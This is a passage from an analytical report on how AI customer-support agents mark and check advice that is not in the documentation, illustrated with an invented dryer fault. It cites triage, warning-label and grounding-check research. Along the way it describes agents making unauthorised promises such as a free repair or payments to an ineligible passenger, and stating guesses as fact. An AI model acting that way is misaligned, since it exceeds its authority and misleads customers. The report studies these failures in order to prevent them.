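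Some of OpenAI's customer-service examples look stricter than Anthropic's coding example, but the two companies may disagree less than this suggests. In one example, an agent for a recipe app declines to discuss sports news and offers cooking advice instead. Sports news is much further from a recipe app's business than a coding question is from a software company's. In two other examples, the agent refuses to make a commitment on which the operator had already set limits. A car sales agent refuses to sell a car for $1, and an agent without authority to offer free shipping refuses it, even though the customer's stored preferences contain an instruction to grant any shipping discount they ask for.

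OpenAI lets operators override its guideline on expressing uncertainty, but not its rule on limiting side effects. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. It added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, so some of the 2025 wording may have changed.

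Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. In its own tests, OpenAI measured compliance with the Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the whole document, so compliance with the advice on uncertainty could be higher or lower.

### Comparing suggestion, silence and escalation

Both companies want their models to weigh the chance and severity of harm, including whether anyone can reverse it, against the benefit of helping. A simple calculation shows what this involves. Let *p* be the chance that a suggestion works, *B* the benefit if it does, *c* the cost of a failed attempt, *q* the chance of serious harm and *H* the size of that harm. The expected value of making the suggestion, meaning its average result over many similar cases, is

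*pB* − (1 − *p*)*c* − *qH*.

The agent compares this with the value of escalating and the value of withholding the suggestion, which is zero if the customer's situation stays the same. Reversibility affects *c* and *H*. If the customer can undo a failed attempt, they lose only the time it took, but some damage, such as a burnt kitchen, can't be undone.

Take the dryer again, with invented figures. Suppose that getting it running is worth £60 to the customer. Another socket has a 30% chance of working, and a failed attempt wastes £2 worth of the customer's time. As long as the customer doesn't use an extension lead, the risk of serious harm is negligible, so the suggestion is worth

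0.3 × £60 − 0.7 × £2 = £16.60.

Bypassing the cut-out has a 50% chance of getting the dryer running, but also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that does £1,000,000 of harm. The wasted effort is too small to matter here, which leaves

0.5 × £60 − 0.001 × £1,000,000 = −£970.

The agent should suggest the socket and withhold the bypass, even though the bypass is more likely to get the dryer working. Askell and Carlsmith recommend imagining 1,000 users sending the same message, because the model's way of answering is in effect a policy for all of them. If 1,000 owners bypass the cut-out, about 500 get a working dryer, worth £30,000 in total, and on average one has a fire.

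Escalation needs its own estimate. Suppose a technician on the phone would start with the socket and could then fix half of the remaining cases, which makes the overall chance of success 65%. If the call costs £12 in staff time and waiting, escalating at once is worth 0.65 × £60 − £12 = £27. Suggesting the socket first, and escalating only if that fails, is worth slightly more:

0.3 × £60 + 0.7 × (0.5 × £60 − £12 − £2) = £29.20.

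A suggestion that is easy to try and reverse is most valuable when nobody is available to take the call. At night, for example, a long wait might raise the cost of the call to £30. Escalating at once would then be worth only £9, and the socket tip alone would be worth nearly twice that.

The calculation has to include the customer's costs as well as the operator's. An operator that considered only its own costs would count every avoided call as a saving and ignore the £2 the customer wasted and much of the damage from a fire.

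### Why the calculation fails for severe hazards

The result depends on how accurate the probabilities are, and an agent can't measure how often a bypassed cut-out starts a fire. For the socket, a rough estimate is enough. With a benefit of £60 if the tip works and a cost of £2 if it doesn't, the tip is worth offering when its chance of working is above 2/62, or about 3%. An agent that estimated 30% would still be right to offer it if the true chance were a ninth of that.

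For the bypass, a mistake about a tiny probability can reverse the decision. If the agent puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected harm falls from £1,000 to £10. The bypass then appears to be worth £20, more than the socket tip. The break-even point is 3 in 100,000, and an agent couldn't tell from a manual or a chat whether the true risk is above or below that.

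Customer feedback won't correct the error quickly. Even if the true risk is 1 in 1,000, nearly all owners who follow the advice will have no fire and half will have a working dryer, so the agent's ratings may look excellent. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the break-even point, the company would need about 100,000 bypassed dryers with no fires.

Choosing between several ideas makes the problem worse. If an agent considers ten possible fixes and picks the one with the highest estimated value, it will tend to pick one whose risk it has underestimated, because underestimating a fix's risk raises its estimated value. Customers can also influence the estimate, for example by claiming to be electricians. Training can make a model's confidence more accurate in general, but it is hard to see how it could teach the model the true rate of an event this rare.

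A fixed prohibition avoids the need for an estimate. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment to rules, but they think clear rules make most sense when errors are very serious, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Advice to disable a safety device meets all of these conditions. Their own absolute prohibitions cover much graver matters, such as serious help with weapons that could cause mass casualties. They accept that such prohibitions will occasionally be wrong, and they want a persuasive argument for breaking one to make the model more suspicious. An operator could set similar prohibitions for a short list of household hazards.

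The drawback of such a prohibition is the good advice it blocks. For the bypass this drawback is small, since even with no risk of fire the advice would be worth only £30 on average. A rule worded too broadly blocks more good advice. For example, an agent banned from giving any electrical advice might fail to tell an owner to unplug a smoking dryer.

Commitments also call for a fixed rule, but for different reasons. The company decides whether to honour an unauthorised promise of a free repair, so the agent can pass the question to someone with authority instead of guessing. The company would lose the £60 that the customer gained, so the promise creates little overall benefit to set against the harm if the company refuses to honour it. Customers also have an obvious reason to push for promises, and a phrase that wins one customer a refund can spread to thousands of others. The rule should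 prohibit only undocumented commitments, because refusing to confirm a refund that the policy clearly grants also does harm.

Putting the rule in the agent's instructions may not be enough, as the payments to the polite but ineligible airline passenger showed. An operator can use software to block an unauthorised payment, but a promise or a dangerous suggestion is harder to block.

### Nurses who may override a protocol

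Telephone triage offers some evidence about how written rules and human judgment work together. At Dutch out-of-hours medical services, nurses answer calls using a program called the Netherlands Triage Standard. The nurse first checks for immediate danger to life, then picks one of 56 main complaints and works through a set of questions. The program assigns an urgency level, from an immediate ambulance to telephone advice. The nurse may raise or lower the level, often after consulting a supervising doctor.

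*Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* (Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, 2020) compared these urgency levels with the final diagnoses of 1,269 patients with possible stroke symptoms. Nurses overrode the program in 42.6% of calls, and two-thirds of those changes raised the urgency. On its own, the program assigned an adequate urgency to 72% of the patients who turned out to have a stroke, a transient ischaemic attack (a brief, stroke-like episode) or another life-threatening condition. The overrides increased this to 86%. Among the other patients, the share with a suitably low urgency fell from 48% to 40%. In total, roughly 100 additional patients with serious conditions received an adequate urgency, and there were roughly 45 additional false alarms.

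Erkelens and colleagues conclude that the overrides improved safety without compromising efficiency, because the confidence intervals for the 48% and the 40% overlap. That conclusion is a little generous, since overlapping intervals are weak evidence of no change, especially when both figures describe the same patients. The scoring also favoured the overrides somewhat. Raising a call to the three-hour level counted as a success if the patient had a minor stroke, but not as a false alarm if the patient had nothing serious. Even so, catching two extra serious cases for each extra false alarm looks like a good trade-off.

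Overrides helped less when callers were short of breath. Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, studied 1,833 adults who called during the COVID-19 pandemic. Staff overrode the same program in 30% of these calls, and 59% of the overrides lowered the urgency. The share of life-threatening cases rated high urgency changed little, from 56% to 54%, while the share of other cases rated low urgency rose from 61% to 65%. In both studies, the results shifted in the same direction as most of the overrides.

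Some evidence also favours written protocols. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* compared 1,294 calls at two Danish services. A panel of doctors judged that nurses with decision software had underestimated the urgency in 3.7% of their calls, compared with 7.3% for general practitioners. The nurses overestimated the urgency in 9.1% of their calls, more often than the general practitioners did. The two groups differed in their training as well as their tools, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

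Protocols of this kind may be cautious by design. In *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety*, emergency doctors gave recommendations on 15,196 calls from a nurse line that used decision software. They agreed with the software in 56% of calls, lowered the urgency in 34% and raised it in 10%. The disagreements alone don't show which recommendation was right.

A nurse who overrides the Dutch program has much less freedom than an agent that improvises a repair, because the nurse only picks another level from the same short list. The nurse can also hear the caller, and in the stroke study nurses consulted a doctor in 59% of the calls. This evidence therefore supports only limited discretion. An agent could decide on its own to treat a problem as more serious than the documentation suggests, for example by passing a vague complaint about heat to a technician. It should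 need a person's approval to treat a problem as less serious.

The program didn't require the Dutch nurses to give a reason for an override. In about 20% of the calls, they changed the urgency without entering the new level, so three doctors had to work it out from the recordings. An operator can have software automatically log an agent's departures from the documentation, at least those the software can detect.

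## How should a reply mark untested advice, and do customers notice?

A reply should keep untested advice separate from documented steps, label it in plain words and say what could go wrong. The evidence that labels help is fairly good. In experiments, readers noticed when a language model expressed doubt about a particular answer, and they accepted fewer wrong answers as a result. General notices that AI can make mistakes had weaker and less consistent effects. But most of these experiments used medical questions, trivia or puzzles. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin's (2026) research review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found few studies of AI advisors that an organisation runs for its own customers.

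### When a model says it isn't sure

Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third group saw answers with no expressions of doubt, and a fourth saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the web.

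People who saw the first-person wording agreed with the AI on 74.8% of questions, compared with 80.9% for those who saw no expression of doubt. They also answered more questions correctly, 72.8% compared with 63.9%. The impersonal wording had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance. People without the AI got 74.2% right, but this comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage because the researchers had made it wrong half the time.

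Kim and colleagues added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have helped by making people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong, people in the group that never saw any doubt reached the correct answer 33% of the time. People in the first-person group did so 52% of the time if the wrong answer carried the doubtful phrase and 44% if it didn't. When the AI was right, accuracy was around 90% in all three cases. This was an exploratory analysis, so small differences mean little, but it suggests that flagging one tip need not discourage customers from following the documented steps around it.

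When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people's willingness to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. This AI hedged half its answers, which is an extreme case, but an operator may still worry about the drop.

Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on a model's trivia answer after different opening phrases:

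| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 responses. Even so, "I'm fairly sure" clearly reassures people more than it warns them. The phrase at the top of the table may be too strong for a support agent, because almost nobody would try a good tip marked that way. Trivia players could look up the answer instead, but an owner with an unusual dryer fault often can't.

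### Without a flag, readers can hardly tell

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers from the text alone. It compared readers' estimates of whether each answer was right with the probability the model had internally assigned to it. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while readers scored about 0.6, which means that very little of the models' useful information about their own errors reached readers.

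In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling whether it was right. If a support agent added three sentences about household voltage to its socket tip, customers would probably find the tip more convincing but be no better at judging it.

Readers' estimates improved when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared when the model's probability was low. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where wording and confidence matched. But people's own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, and across the multiple-choice experiments they chose its answer 82% of the time.

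Participants in Kim's first-person group could search the web themselves, and they reported doing so on 34% of the questions where the AI sounded unsure and 23% of the other questions. A flag probably improves decisions mainly when the reader has another way to check the answer. An owner who reads "we haven't tested this" also needs to know how to try the step safely or whom to ask.

### A flag in the wrong place

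In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied what happens when an AI expresses doubt about the wrong things. They showed 210 people excerpts from a puzzle game in which an AI had to pick the piece its human partner described. Participants played the partner's role and decided whether to accept each move. Most couldn't see the board, so they had to judge from the AI's message.

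| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and an exact description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with doubt added to about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with doubt added wherever the model reported high uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

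Well-placed doubt worked very well, but placing it required already knowing which moves were wrong. When the doubt was based on the model's own reported uncertainty, it fell on right and wrong moves almost indiscriminately. In the study, 36% of the moves were right. At that rate, adding well-placed doubt to the descriptions would stop people from accepting about 13 wrong moves and 2 right ones in every hundred. Adding doubt based on the model's reported uncertainty would stop them from accepting about 4 wrong moves and 7 right ones.

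A support agent can flag advice based on whether the manual contains a step for this dryer and this error code. This is a better basis than the model's uncertainty because software can at least try to check the manual. Even if the model is very confident in the tip about the wall socket, the tip still needs a flag because nobody at the company has tested it.

The exact description expressed no doubt, but it cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57% and barely reduced acceptance of right ones. People could compare what the AI had done with what they had asked for. A reply that names the dryer model and the error code gives a customer the same chance to spot a mistake.

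One plain sentence about the untested step is probably better than a percentage beside every line. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions like Kim's and showed the AI's uncertainty as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words. The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. With the step-by-step scores, people opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, perhaps because a diagram full of scores makes the answer look already checked. None of the three displays improved accuracy.

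### Does a standing disclaimer do the same job?

Many chatbots display a fixed notice that AI can make mistakes. The notice is easy to add, and the operator doesn't have to work out which statements need it.

The best evidence for adding a notice to advice comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In the study, 400 people were given two logic questions from a law school entrance test and asked to estimate the contents of two jars from photographs. They answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For some participants, every piece of advice ended with a notice beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". These participants became better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice on the logic questions. Highlighting words for which the model's uncertainty was high did not reliably produce this improvement, and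 neither method produced a reliable improvement on the jar estimates.

Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. They conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising.

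But describing the kind of error may not be enough. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment with 669 writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing an AI-written paragraph and again before choosing a final version. Some warnings were specific, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. None reliably changed how often people edited the text or preferred it to their own. The warnings did not point to a particular sentence, though, and the writers may have liked the result anyway.

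People also dislike vague warnings. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Respondents reacted badly to general statements about mistakes and better to guidance on checking results and giving feedback. Seventy per cent already believed that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so a notice saying this told them little.

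About three-quarters of the people Kelley and colleagues asked about checking said they did it at least some of the time. People probably overstate how often they check. In Kim's experiment, participants who saw AI answers said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds of the questions, but they had opened a link for only about a third. One participant explained that a link title matching the AI's answer was enough confirmation. A support agent's source labels therefore have to be right, because many customers will trust a label such as "page 18 of the manual" without looking at the page.

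None of these experiments compared a standing disclaimer with a plain sentence of doubt about one claim, so the case for the sentence rests on comparing different studies. A standing disclaimer doesn't show customers which claim to doubt, and the Munich court gave little weight to the AI label on Google's overviews. An operator can keep the disclaimer, but its replies still need to flag the specific claim in doubt.

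### What physical warnings can teach

Research on labels and signs is much older than research on chatbots. The psychologist Michael Wogalter developed a widely used model that traces a warning from its source, through a channel such as a label, to the person it should protect. That person has to notice the warning, attend to it for long enough, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to comply and act. A failure at any stage can make the later ones irrelevant. If 90% of the people who reached each of these six stages passed it, about 53% would comply.

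A flag in a chat can fail in the same way. Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had sounded unsure. Of the 186 who had seen such wording, 102 thought the AI could not settle the question. A few thought the phrase was there to avoid liability or to make the AI appear thoughtful, so although they noticed and understood the wording, they may not have believed it.

People also pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it unchanged, which psychologists call habituation. This is likely to happen with a fixed disclaimer. Most customers contact a dryer company too rarely to get used to its disclaimer, but they may already have learned to ignore similar ones elsewhere. Bo and colleagues suggest that their disclaimer might lose its effect over time. Their participants saw only four pieces of AI advice, and Kim's saw eight, so neither experiment could show whether a flag still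 works at the fiftieth reply. An operator can limit habituation by flagging only the advice that needs it.

Whether people follow a warning also depends heavily on how much effort it takes. In experiments by Wogalter and others, people who read a warning to wear protective equipment were much more likely to do so when it was within reach than when they had to fetch it. This probably applies to chat too. Blanchard and colleagues found that source citations, which make an answer easier to check, had more reliable effects than most other features of a reply. Offering to book a technician saves the customer nearly all the work that "Consult a qualified technician" leaves to them.

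Early research on warnings also found that people complied more when a warning came before the instructions than after them. A customer standing beside the dryer with a phone may act on each sentence as they read it, so the order could matter at least as much in a chat as on a label.

### A format for replies

Once the operator has decided that an untested suggestion is worth making, these findings point to a format, although nobody has tested it as a whole:

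1. Put documented steps first, with the name of the document, the product model and the error code they apply to.
2. Put the untested step in a separate part, under a label such as "Not in the manual, and we haven't tested it".
3. State any hazard, and how to avoid it, before the step itself.
4. Say whether the customer can undo the step and what should make them stop.
5. Mention the warranty if the step could affect it.
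6. Make no commitment without a source.

In an emergency, such as a burning smell, the safety instruction comes first.

A reply that names the model and error code it applies to helps customers catch forced mapping. An owner whose display shows E7 has a good chance of noticing that the reply gives a step meant for E4.

The label describes where the advice came from, not how sure the model is. "The manual doesn't cover this" tells the customer that the manual has no answer, whereas "I'm not sure" could also mean that the agent misread it. Blanchard and colleagues note that explicit statements that no source data exist have changed people's behaviour in research, but they doubt that an organisation's AI advisor would volunteer one. An operator would have to require it. If the step comes from a related product, the label should identify that product: "This is from the TD30 manual, and your TD40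 may be different."

When a reply includes both an untested step and a warning from the manual, it should cite the manual for the warning. People rely less on advice that seems to be marked as uncertain. If "we haven't tested this" appears to cover the manual's ban on extension leads as well, some customers will treat the ban as a guess.

"This won't affect your warranty" is a commitment, even when it is meant only to reassure, so the agent needs a passage in the warranty terms that supports it. If the terms don't settle the question and the step involves more than moving a plug, the agent should advise the customer to ask about the warranty before trying it.

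### The dryer reply in three versions

Suppose the dryer in the earlier example is an invented model called the TD40, the code on its display is E4, and a separate page of its manual forbids extension leads. The customer has done the reset but not yet cleaned the filter. Here is a reply with no marking:

> Clean the lint filter, then plug the dryer into a different wall socket. That will clear the E4 code. If it comes back, we'll repair the dryer free of charge.

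This reply is short and easy to follow, and its first step is correct. But the customer can't tell that the manual supports cleaning the filter but not the advice about the socket. "That will clear the E4 code" is a guess stated as fact. The reply also leaves out the ban on extension leads and offers a free repair that nobody authorised.

An operator that worries about liability might produce something like this:

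> I'm an AI assistant and can make mistakes, so I recommend verifying all information before acting on it. Cleaning the lint filter may help, but it might not fix the issue. Trying a different wall socket could also help, but results vary. It's always best to take appropriate safety precautions and to consult a qualified professional if you're in doubt. Some actions may affect your warranty.

Nothing here is false, and the promise is gone. But the reply hedges the documented filter step as heavily as the untested one, so a customer might skip the filter. "Appropriate safety precautions" is no help to someone who doesn't know that an extension lead is dangerous. The sentence about the warranty may worry the customer, who can't tell which actions it refers to.

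A well-marked reply could read:

> **From the TD40 manual, page 18, for code E4**
>
> You've already done the reset, so the next step is to clean the lint filter. Then start the dryer again.
>
> **If the code comes back (this step isn't in the manual, and we haven't tested it)**
>
> A different wall socket might help. WARNING: The manual says never to use an extension lead, because it can overheat and start a fire. If the cable doesn't reach another wall socket, skip this step.
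>
> Otherwise, switch the dryer off, move the plug and start the dryer again. You can move the plug back afterwards. If you smell burning, switch the dryer off, unplug it and don't use it again until a technician has checked it.
>
> **If that doesn't help**
>
> I can book a call with a technician. I can't confirm whether a repair would be free, but the service team can check your warranty.

The customer can see what the manual supports and where the warning comes from. The agent doesn't say whether the socket affects the warranty, because nothing in the documentation suggests that it does and the agent has no basis for ruling it out. Even offering to book a call is a commitment, so the agent should do so only if it has a tool for booking calls.

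The main drawback of this version is that it is several times as long as the unmarked one, so on a phone the warning could end up below the edge of the screen. The agent could send only the filter step first and hold back the socket advice until the customer reports that the code is still there. Many customers would then never need to read the untested part.

Tone can also weaken a flag. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people agreed more often with a warm-toned chatbot specifically when its information was wrong. Agents can still sound friendly, but "Great news, there's one more thing that should sort this out!" is a bad way to introduce an untested step.

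If an agent reliably flags untested advice, customers may learn to trust its unflagged advice. A missed flag could then do more harm than it would from an agent that customers already doubt. Kim's participants showed no sign of this, but they used the system for about twenty minutes. They also caught more errors in the answers without doubtful wording.

### Voice calls

Participants in all of these experiments read text on a screen, so how well spoken flags work is mostly guesswork. A caller can't see a heading or a separate block, or glance back to check which steps came from the manual. A synthetic voice may also read a guess in the same confident tone as a quotation.

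The distinction therefore has to be in the sentences themselves, and it has to come early. Callers interrupt, and some will start moving the plug while the agent is still talking. If the flag comes at the end, they may never hear it. The agent could give the filter step, wait for the result, and then continue:

> The manual has nothing more for this code. Moving the plug to another wall socket might help, but we haven't tested it. The manual says never to use an extension lead, because it could start a fire. Would you like to try another socket, or shall I put you through to a technician?

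The closing question gives the caller an easy alternative to the untested step. It also makes the agent pause before giving further instructions, so the caller has time to take in the warning. If several steps are untested, the agent should repeat the warning with each one, because a caller who has just walked to the utility room and back may forget that it still applies.

The agent can also text or email the written version during the call, so the caller has the page number and the warning in front of them at the dryer. This works only if the message keeps the labels. A summary that lists "clean filter, change socket" as two equal steps would remove the distinction the agent just explained.

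## How can a system detect that a reply has left the documentation?

Software can compare each claim in a draft reply with the documentation and label or hold back any claim the documentation doesn't support. This can catch invented claims, but it misses a documented step given in the wrong situation unless the software also considers what the customer has reported. Other checks run before the agent writes anything, or follow the whole conversation. Most of the conversation-level systems tested in 2026 check changes to customers' accounts but not the advice customers receive.

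### Checking a reply claim by claim

Take two sentences from the unmarked dryer reply: "Clean the lint filter, then plug the dryer into a different wall socket. That will clear the E4 code." A grounding check on them has four steps:

1. Split the reply into claims. An instruction is neither true nor false, so the software has to reword it. These sentences yield three claims: the TD40 manual says to clean the filter for E4, it says to try another socket for E4, and these steps will clear the code.
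2. Find the passage that should support each claim. Page 18 covers the filter. The closest match for the socket is the page that forbids extension leads, and the closest match for the last claim is page 18 again.
3. Test whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. Page 18 entails the claim about the filter. The ban on extension leads mentions sockets but doesn't recommend changing them. Page 18 says what to do about E4, not that it will work.
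4. Pass, label or block. The filter step passes. The socket tip gets a label saying that it is untested and not in the manual. The software blocks "That will clear the E4 code", and the agent has to rewrite or drop it.

If the reply also offers a free repair, the software should block the offer unless the warranty terms support it.

A claim can lack support because the manual doesn't cover it or because the manual contradicts it. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates such cases with four labels: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a small model to compare each claim with each chunk of the source, then subtracts the strongest contradiction score from the strongest entailment score. With invented figures, the filter step might score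 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96, the socket tip 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, and "use an extension lead" 0.02 − 0.95 = −0.93. An operator could label claims near zero and block negative ones. But a claim that one page supports and another contradicts would also score near zero, so keeping both scores would be safer.

Splitting a reply helps only if the software then finds the right evidence for each part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this on Twitter rumours in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They scored a model's verdicts with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. The model scored 0.56 on whole rumours and 0.63 when the researchers split each rumour, gave each part its own evidence and supplied the correct verdict on each part. With matched evidence but no verdicts, it scored 0.55. On a general fact-checking dataset, splitting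 without matched evidence or verdicts lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69. They also found that a wrong verdict on one part did more harm than "unverified", so a checker needs a way to report that it can't tell.

Checkers also struggle with claims that go slightly further than the source. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gives the example of a model that was told most programmes require a test score of 6.5 and wrote "the score needed is 6.5". "That will clear the E4 code" goes beyond page 18 in a similar way. Mohammadi gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B reference material and told them to stay within it. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also one of two judges, found added or strengthened claims in its own answers to 2% of the parts that the material covered, and in Llama's answers to 8%. The other judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. Mohammadi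 also labelled 30 parts by hand, and the two judges agreed with 20 and 22 of those labels.

Even specialised checkers make many errors. The method in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) approves a claim only if every part of it has support. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims, was 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. If a checker were right 71% of the time on each kind, then in a set of 100 claims with 10 unsupported, it would catch about 7 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 26 of the other 90. The models in that test were small, so a larger one may do better. But requiring support for every part of a reply also makes long replies more likely to be wrongly rejected. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims would reject about 23% of sound replies with five claims, assuming its errors are independent.

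### A real step in the wrong situation

An agent might respond to a dryer's E7 error code with the filter step meant for E4. Software that checks only whether the step appears in the documentation will find it on page 18 and approve the reply, even though the agent applied the step to the wrong code.

Checks based on similarity have the same weakness. *Conformal Factuality Control* uses its four labels to set a threshold, and then filters new answers with a simpler score. For a claim *c* in answer to a question *x*, the score is

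*R*(*c*) = max over documents *d* of [sim(*x*, *d*) × sim(*c*, *d*)],

where sim measures how close two embeddings are, and a negative product counts as zero. A question about a dryer code and a claim about a lint filter are both close to page 18. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.9, the score is 0.72, and changing E4 to E7 in the question will probably hardly affect it. Gil de Avalle and colleagues therefore suggest treating close wording as a sign of risk, since their models made this error most often when the technician's words resembled the procedure.

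They recommend testing the customer's latest statement against the current step. In the notation of their flowcharts, checking that a step *a* exists means checking that *a* is in *V*. A check on applicability also requires an arrow *e* from the current step *v* to *a* whose label the customer's statement *o* entails:

*o* ⊨ ℓ(*e*) for some arrow *e* from *v* to *a*.

For the dryer, the software needs three facts:

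| Fact | Where to get it | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Product model | Purchase record, or the plate on the machine | A step from the TD30 manual given to a TD40 owner |
| Current step | A record of what the customer has already tried | Advice to repeat the reset, or to skip the filter |
| Reported symptom | The code on the display and the customer's own words | Filter cleaning as the answer to a burning smell |

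If one of these is missing, the agent should ask for it before giving a step. Ordinary code can compare model numbers and error codes exactly, but deciding whether "it smells a bit hot" matches a symptom in the manual takes a language model. Gil de Avalle and colleagues warn that a generative model used as a checker may be misled by the same shared vocabulary as the agent. They didn't build such a checker, so its error rate is unknown. The checker would also need documentation that states when each step applies, and many help pages don't state this.

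### Checking before the agent answers

An operator can also test the retrieved passages before the agent writes a reply. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if the information in it allows some plausible answer. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient. Page 18 is sufficient for "What should I do after the reset?" but not for "Will the repair be free?" The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can run it during a live conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

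Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Part of this drop is desirable, because the passages often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient.

The models also answered correctly on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, and for others the model supplied the missing information from its training. Refusing whenever the passages fell short would have lost those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency verdict with the model's confidence to predict errors, and had the model abstain when the predicted risk was too high. This raised accuracy on the questions the models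 did answer by 2% to 10%.

That compromise suits trivia better than customer support. An agent that correctly guesses that refunds take 14 days has told the customer something it had no basis for, and guessing will produce a wrong figure for another product. For commitments, an operator should probably require passages that are sufficient to support the answer, however confident the model is.

Later studies have looked more closely at what happens when passages don't contain enough to answer a question. Mohammadi lists several, including AbstentionBench (2025), which tests abstention (declining to answer) across many datasets, and a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and Wu that grades evidence on five levels instead of two. Both give one verdict per answer, but customers often ask several things at once, and Mohammadi's own test scores each part separately. In one case, a student asks whether an overseas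 degree qualifies, what English score they need and whether their average is high enough, and the material may cover only one or two of these.

Without instructions on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts it didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Mohammadi then added two sentences telling the models to answer only from the material and to say where it didn't cover a part. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama, but Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the material did cover. This was a pilot with 30 cases and two fairly small models, but the instruction takes almost no effort to add, so every operator should try it. It may work less well in troubleshooting, where even with DiagFlowBench's improved prompt, about one in ten off-procedure replies still led to a forced mapping.

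A verdict of "insufficient" applies only to the passages that the search found. In the shipbuilder study, the search missed the right passage more often than it found it, so an agent should search again before telling a customer that the manual has no answer. Before the system in *PassiveQA* (2026) writes a refusal, it identifies whether the question is too vague, the documents are unrelated to it, or they lack the necessary details. An agent should ask a follow-up question if the customer's question is vague, and refer the customer to someone who knows the details if they are missing.

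Some automatic graders penalise an agent for admitting it doesn't know. Mohammadi scored 20 answers with RAGAS, a widely used tool that measures what share of an answer's statements the context supports. RAGAS gave every answer less than full marks, including five that Mohammadi had judged faultless, partly because it counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported. No single passage can support "the manual doesn't cover this", because that is a claim about the whole manual. A grounding check therefore has to treat such sentences separately, or it will encourage the agent to guess.

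### Verifiers that follow the conversation

Whether an action is allowed can depend on what the customer said ten messages ago. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) presents PolicyGuard, a second language model placed between the agent and its tools. When the agent tries to change a booking or issue a payment, PolicyGuard reads the whole conversation, the company's policy and a checklist for that tool. It either approves the action or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing, such as the customer's consent.

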